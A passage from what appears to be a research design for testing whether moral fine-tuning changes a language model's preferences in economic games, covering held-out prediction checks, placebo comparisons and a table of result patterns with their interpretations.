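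A narrower distribution would not be surprising, since Shapira and colleagues cite several studies in which preference optimisation reduced the variety of a model's outputs. Comparison with the placebo version can help show whether the moral examples had any further effect, because any narrowing from fine-tuning in general should appear there too.

The laboratory should also test whether the fitted types predict new choices, by estimating the weights for each introduction from half of the games and predicting the choices in the other half. If separate weights predict the base model's choices no better than one pooled set, the introductions have not revealed distinct types. If even the pooled weights predict poorly, the critic is right that there is no base preference to compare. The laboratory could then still show that a fine-tuned version has a stable preference, but not that training changed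 an earlier one.

The distribution will depend on which introductions the researchers write, so they should fix the set in advance and check the results against a second set written by different people.

### How to interpret the results

Each pattern below describes how the moral fine-tunes differ from the placebo fine-tunes across repeated training runs. Results may combine several patterns. For example, a model may acquire a higher Kantian weight and also become less noisy.

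| Pattern | What it supports |
|---|---|
| κ rises towards its training value. The same weights predict choices in new games, including those where a Kantian exploits, and continue to do so when wording, partner, history or language changes. | An installed preference |
| The model gives, invests and returns more in almost every game, including those where the moral utility function recommends exploitation. | A general shift towards giving |
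| Choices change in prisoner's dilemmas with new payoffs, but not in trust games or when the same payoffs appear in an unfamiliar story. | A task-bound rule |
| λ falls while α, β and κ stay about the same. Choices that the model already favoured become more frequent. | Reduced noise |
| Predictions about other players change. Choices differ when the partner's behaviour is unknown, but the difference disappears when the prompt states the partner's rule. | Changed beliefs |
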